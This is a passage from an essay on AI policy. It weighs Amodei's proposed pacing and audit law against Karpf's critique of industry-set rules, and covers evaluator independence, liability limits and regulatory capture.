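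In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The accord lacks the last two. If Congress passed them in a strong form, developers would for the first time have to obey a limit on their pace that they had not set themselves. Trump said the same month that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", so the proposal has little chance at present.

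### Who should decide

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that chief executives should not be writing these rules. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that every part of the plan in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that became inconvenient.

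Karpf's best example is the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic can send away an evaluator it has invited whenever it wishes. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply for jobs with the people they were evaluating, but matching the company's salaries would make them dependent on money from the industry. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

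METR's unwelcome finding about the speed of Anthropic's development counts somewhat against this prediction, but it did Anthropic little harm. The arrangement will face a harder test if METR concludes that the company should not train or release a model.

Karpf would rather have public bodies make and enforce the rules, and cites former FTC head Lina Khan's suggestion that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. But fines and lawsuits work best on harms that happen often and leave someone able to sue. They are poorly suited to a single catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

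In the companies' defense, Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends heavily on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the people doing this work understand it best. He also now asks for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. This answers part of the criticism Karpf made two months earlier. It does not answer the objection about consent, because expertise in making models safer does not give anyone the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

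Anthropic has also moved both towards and away from caution. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that the company would not pace the frontier on its own, but a month later it announced its 14-day wait. Although this change was towards caution, it supports Karpf's point that the company can revise its commitments whenever it likes.

Strict rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Karpf suspects that Amodei wants this kind of protection when he asks the government to require tests that Anthropic already performs.

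Lawmakers can reduce the burden on smaller developers. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A government could also pay evaluators itself, using a levy on developers in proportion to their revenue. Exempting small companies carries a risk, however, because their models can also be dangerous.

A rule that kept newcomers out could lower the risk of an accident, because in Armstrong and colleagues' basic model, developers face less pressure to cut corners when there are fewer of them. It would also leave more power with the few remaining companies, three of which answer to one or two founders.
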